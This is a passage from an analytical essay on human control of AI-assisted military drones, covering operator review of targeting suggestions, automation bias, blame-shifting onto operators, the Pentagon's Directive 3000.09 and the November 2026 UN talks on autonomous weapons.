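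An army can also check whether operators really review the software's suggestions by counting how many they approve. In the earlier example, only 18 of the 67 reports were true, and the careful operator approved 26. An operator who approves 64 isn't reviewing them, whatever the procedure requires. The army could test this more directly by planting mistakes and seeing whether she catches them.

However, an army has to want to check whether a person's approval amounts to control. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a review by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the American government for Congress. It surveyed officials on ten military AI projects, some of which identify targets automatically. Officials on three projects didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment,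 and officials on four said their project's requirements weren't aligned with the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI. The office that helps teach those principles had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026. The survey covered just ten of more than 300 projects, and some were at an early stage, but the results suggest that even the organisation that wrote a standard may not check whether it is met.

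Foreign inspectors would have a much harder job, because a drone's settings can change in minutes and no army is likely to hand over recordings of its attacks during a war. The objection is therefore strong against a treaty that depends on outside inspection, but weak against using the standard in an army's own orders and training.

### Delay and error

Others object that a person makes the system slower and less accurate. Kahn gives the example of an F/A-18 fighter launching by catapult from an American aircraft carrier. The flight computer sets the aircraft's angle, and the pilot keeps both hands off the stick because manual corrections make a crash more likely. According to the Navy's flight manual, the pilot should "attempt to remain out of the loop" while closely monitoring the launch.

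The catapult example is good evidence against requiring people to steer everything, but weaker evidence against letting them choose targets. Everyone agrees what a good launch looks like, and engineers can test thousands of them. Deciding whether to destroy a lorry that carries both shells and bread requires a judgment about what matters, and faster reflexes don't provide one. The example is also compatible with the tracking condition, since the computer does what the pilot has good reason to want.

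People do add errors when they approve targets. The Federation of American Scientists' *weapons autonomy* quotes the original 2012 version of the American directive, which lists human error and failures in how people and machines interact among the causes of unintended attacks. But a careful reviewer can remove more errors than she adds, as the careful operator did with the 67 reports.

Andrew Hoskins, who studies AI and war at the University of Edinburgh, told UNITED24 Media that the human in the loop is "a nonsensical argument" because operators are almost always under pressure to defer to the machine's speed and authority. He thinks everyone is happy if an operator agrees with the AI and is right, but if she disagrees and turns out to be right, it ultimately changes nothing.

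A refusal changes a great deal for the people in the lorry the operator spares, but Hoskins is right that she is under pressure to approve. A correct refusal usually leaves nothing to see, while a missed enemy may kill someone in her unit the next day. Her power to refuse therefore depends partly on what happens to her afterwards. If commanders question every refusal but no approvals, operators will learn to approve. Hoskins has identified a way human control can fail, but armies can address it, so it isn't a reason to think control is impossible.

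### A state under attack

Hoskins also thinks that a state facing "an existential threat" will use whatever means it can, and that international law will always clash with this to some extent. If a drone without human control could stop an assault, it would be hard to tell the soldiers under attack to wait for a better procedure.

Ukraine faces such a threat but hasn't officially drawn this conclusion. UNITED24 Media, a government-backed outlet, reports that the defence ministry's rules prohibit fully autonomous operation and require a person to verify targets in the final stages of an interception. It also says that Ukraine has no official policy or framework for deploying autonomous weapons, so it is unclear how firmly the rules bind units at the front. Iryna Terekh of Fire Point also wants a person to make the final decision. At the United Nations in November 2026, Ukraine was among the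 states that supported or would accept a new protocol on autonomous weapons, according to a Guardian report relayed by LB.ua.

Ukraine has reasons besides principle for these positions. It depends on foreign support, a treaty would also restrict Russia, and it gave up little by supporting a proposal that others were likely to block. The claimed test near Bakhmut suggests that some Ukrainian developers have been willing to go further than the ministry's rules allow. Still, an army has a selfish reason to want human control of its drones, because a drone that attacks everything it sees will also attack a lost friendly patrol.

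The objection would be decisive against a rule that a person must be able to stop every attack until impact, since jamming would then defeat most of Ukraine's radio-controlled drones. The five tests don't require this. They allow a drone locked onto an isolated gun to finish its attack, and they allow quick approval when there is little to check. They hinder an army most where a mistake would probably kill civilians. A state fighting for its survival may still decide to accept those deaths, but it should defend that decision openly instead of pointing to an operator who pressed a button.

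### The moral crumple zone

When an attack goes wrong, investigators will first find the operator who approved it. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares people in this position to a car's crumple zone, which folds up in a crash to protect the people inside. The human nearest to the system takes the blame for it, despite having barely any influence over it, and this protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

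In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car in Arizona hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road. Federal investigators found that the safety driver had been looking at her phone, that the software made no allowance for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, and that Uber's safety culture was inadequate. Prosecutors charged the driver but not the company. She could have braked, so the charge wasn't baseless, but people are bad at watching a machine that nearly always works.

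A log can accurately record an operator's approval but leave out the circumstances in which it was given. Suppose a log shows that the software drew a box around a vehicle at 14:03:07 and that an operator confirmed the attack three seconds later. The vehicle was an ambulance. The log doesn't record that she had four other drones to deal with, that an update the week before had changed how the software recognises vans, or that her commander had criticised her for refusing too often.

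Kahn expects armed forces to write rules that assign responsibility for accidents with autonomous systems, as they do when ships run aground. They probably will, but a rule can assign blame to someone who had no control. A ship's captain has authority over the crew, course and speed, but an operator with three seconds to decide chose neither the number of drones nor the software.

The five tests help assign responsibility more fairly. If the operator had too little time, the commander who gave her five drones should answer for that. If she didn't know about the update, the people who installed it without telling her should answer too. But if she had 20 seconds, a clear picture of a red cross and no pressure to approve, most of the blame is hers. Visser writes that commanders receive responsibility and accountability along with their authority, which supports examining their decisions before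 those of their subordinates.

A strike can also end with nobody held responsible. The Pentagon punished nobody for the Kabul strike. In February 2026, an American strike in Iran hit a girls' school and killed more than 100 people. Hindustan Times' *U.S. Was Unprepared for Drone Warfare, Pentagon’s Emil Michael Says* reports that an AI targeting system had played a part in planning the strike, and that the United States hadn't released the findings of its investigation. The tracing condition requires that someone involved understood what the system could get wrong, and outsiders can't tell whether anyone did until the findings are released.

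### What the rules require

The January 2023 version of Directive 3000.09 still appears to be in force, since the Pentagon seems to have published no update by late November 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11*, which ordered the update, calls for AI systems that respect the chain of command. That protects commanders' authority, but it doesn't ensure that an operator has enough time or information.

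The directive covers several of the five tests. Besides the general requirement of human judgement, it requires weapons to complete their attacks within the time and area that commanders and operators intend. A weapon that can't do so must end the attack or get further instructions. Operators must be able to understand the controls easily, see the system's status and know how to switch functions on and off. Gallego lists area limits and the ability to end an attack among the safeguards the update could weaken.

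These rules don't forbid target lock after link loss, because the drone is still attacking the object its operator chose. They also set no minimum time for a decision, so an operator could have three seconds as long as somebody senior considers that level of judgement appropriate. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said in November 2026, "We have to have appropriate human judgment at every level. Period." This commits the Pentagon to the phrase without clarifying it. The Pentagon's targeting doctrine, revised in April, suggests that the speed of future war may require "completely autonomous systems". According to NDTV, it also calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines on decisions made with AI, but doesn't provide them.

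International talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. In 2019 its members endorsed eleven nonbinding guiding principles. Under one of them, people must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons, because accountability cannot pass to a machine. Kahn notes that the experts' more recent draft text refers to automation bias, so the negotiators have at least considered how operators behave.

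The convention's Seventh Review Conference met in Geneva from 16 November 2026 and ended early on 21 November without agreeing to negotiate a binding treaty. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that around 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan. The 128 members decide by consensus, so any one can block a proposal.

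Instead of adopting a binding treaty, countries agreed that a group of government experts would spend two years developing an instrument on autonomous weapons and recommend whether to make it binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). The conference's president, Julien Thöni, said in Yeni Şafak's *Cenevre'de ölümcül otonom silahlar için mutabakat sağlandı* that the result could be binding, non-binding or a mixture, and that countries would decide at the end. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the missed opportunity. It wants to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or directly target people, and to limit the rest.

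For now, the conference changes nothing for drone operators, who remain bound by the existing law of war. Even a strong treaty might not cover most of them. The talks concern weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention, such as a drone that searches for tanks and attacks them on its own. A drone that waits three seconds for someone to press "confirm" could fall outside the treaty, because a person approves every attack. To cover it, the experts would have to specify how much time and information that person needs.
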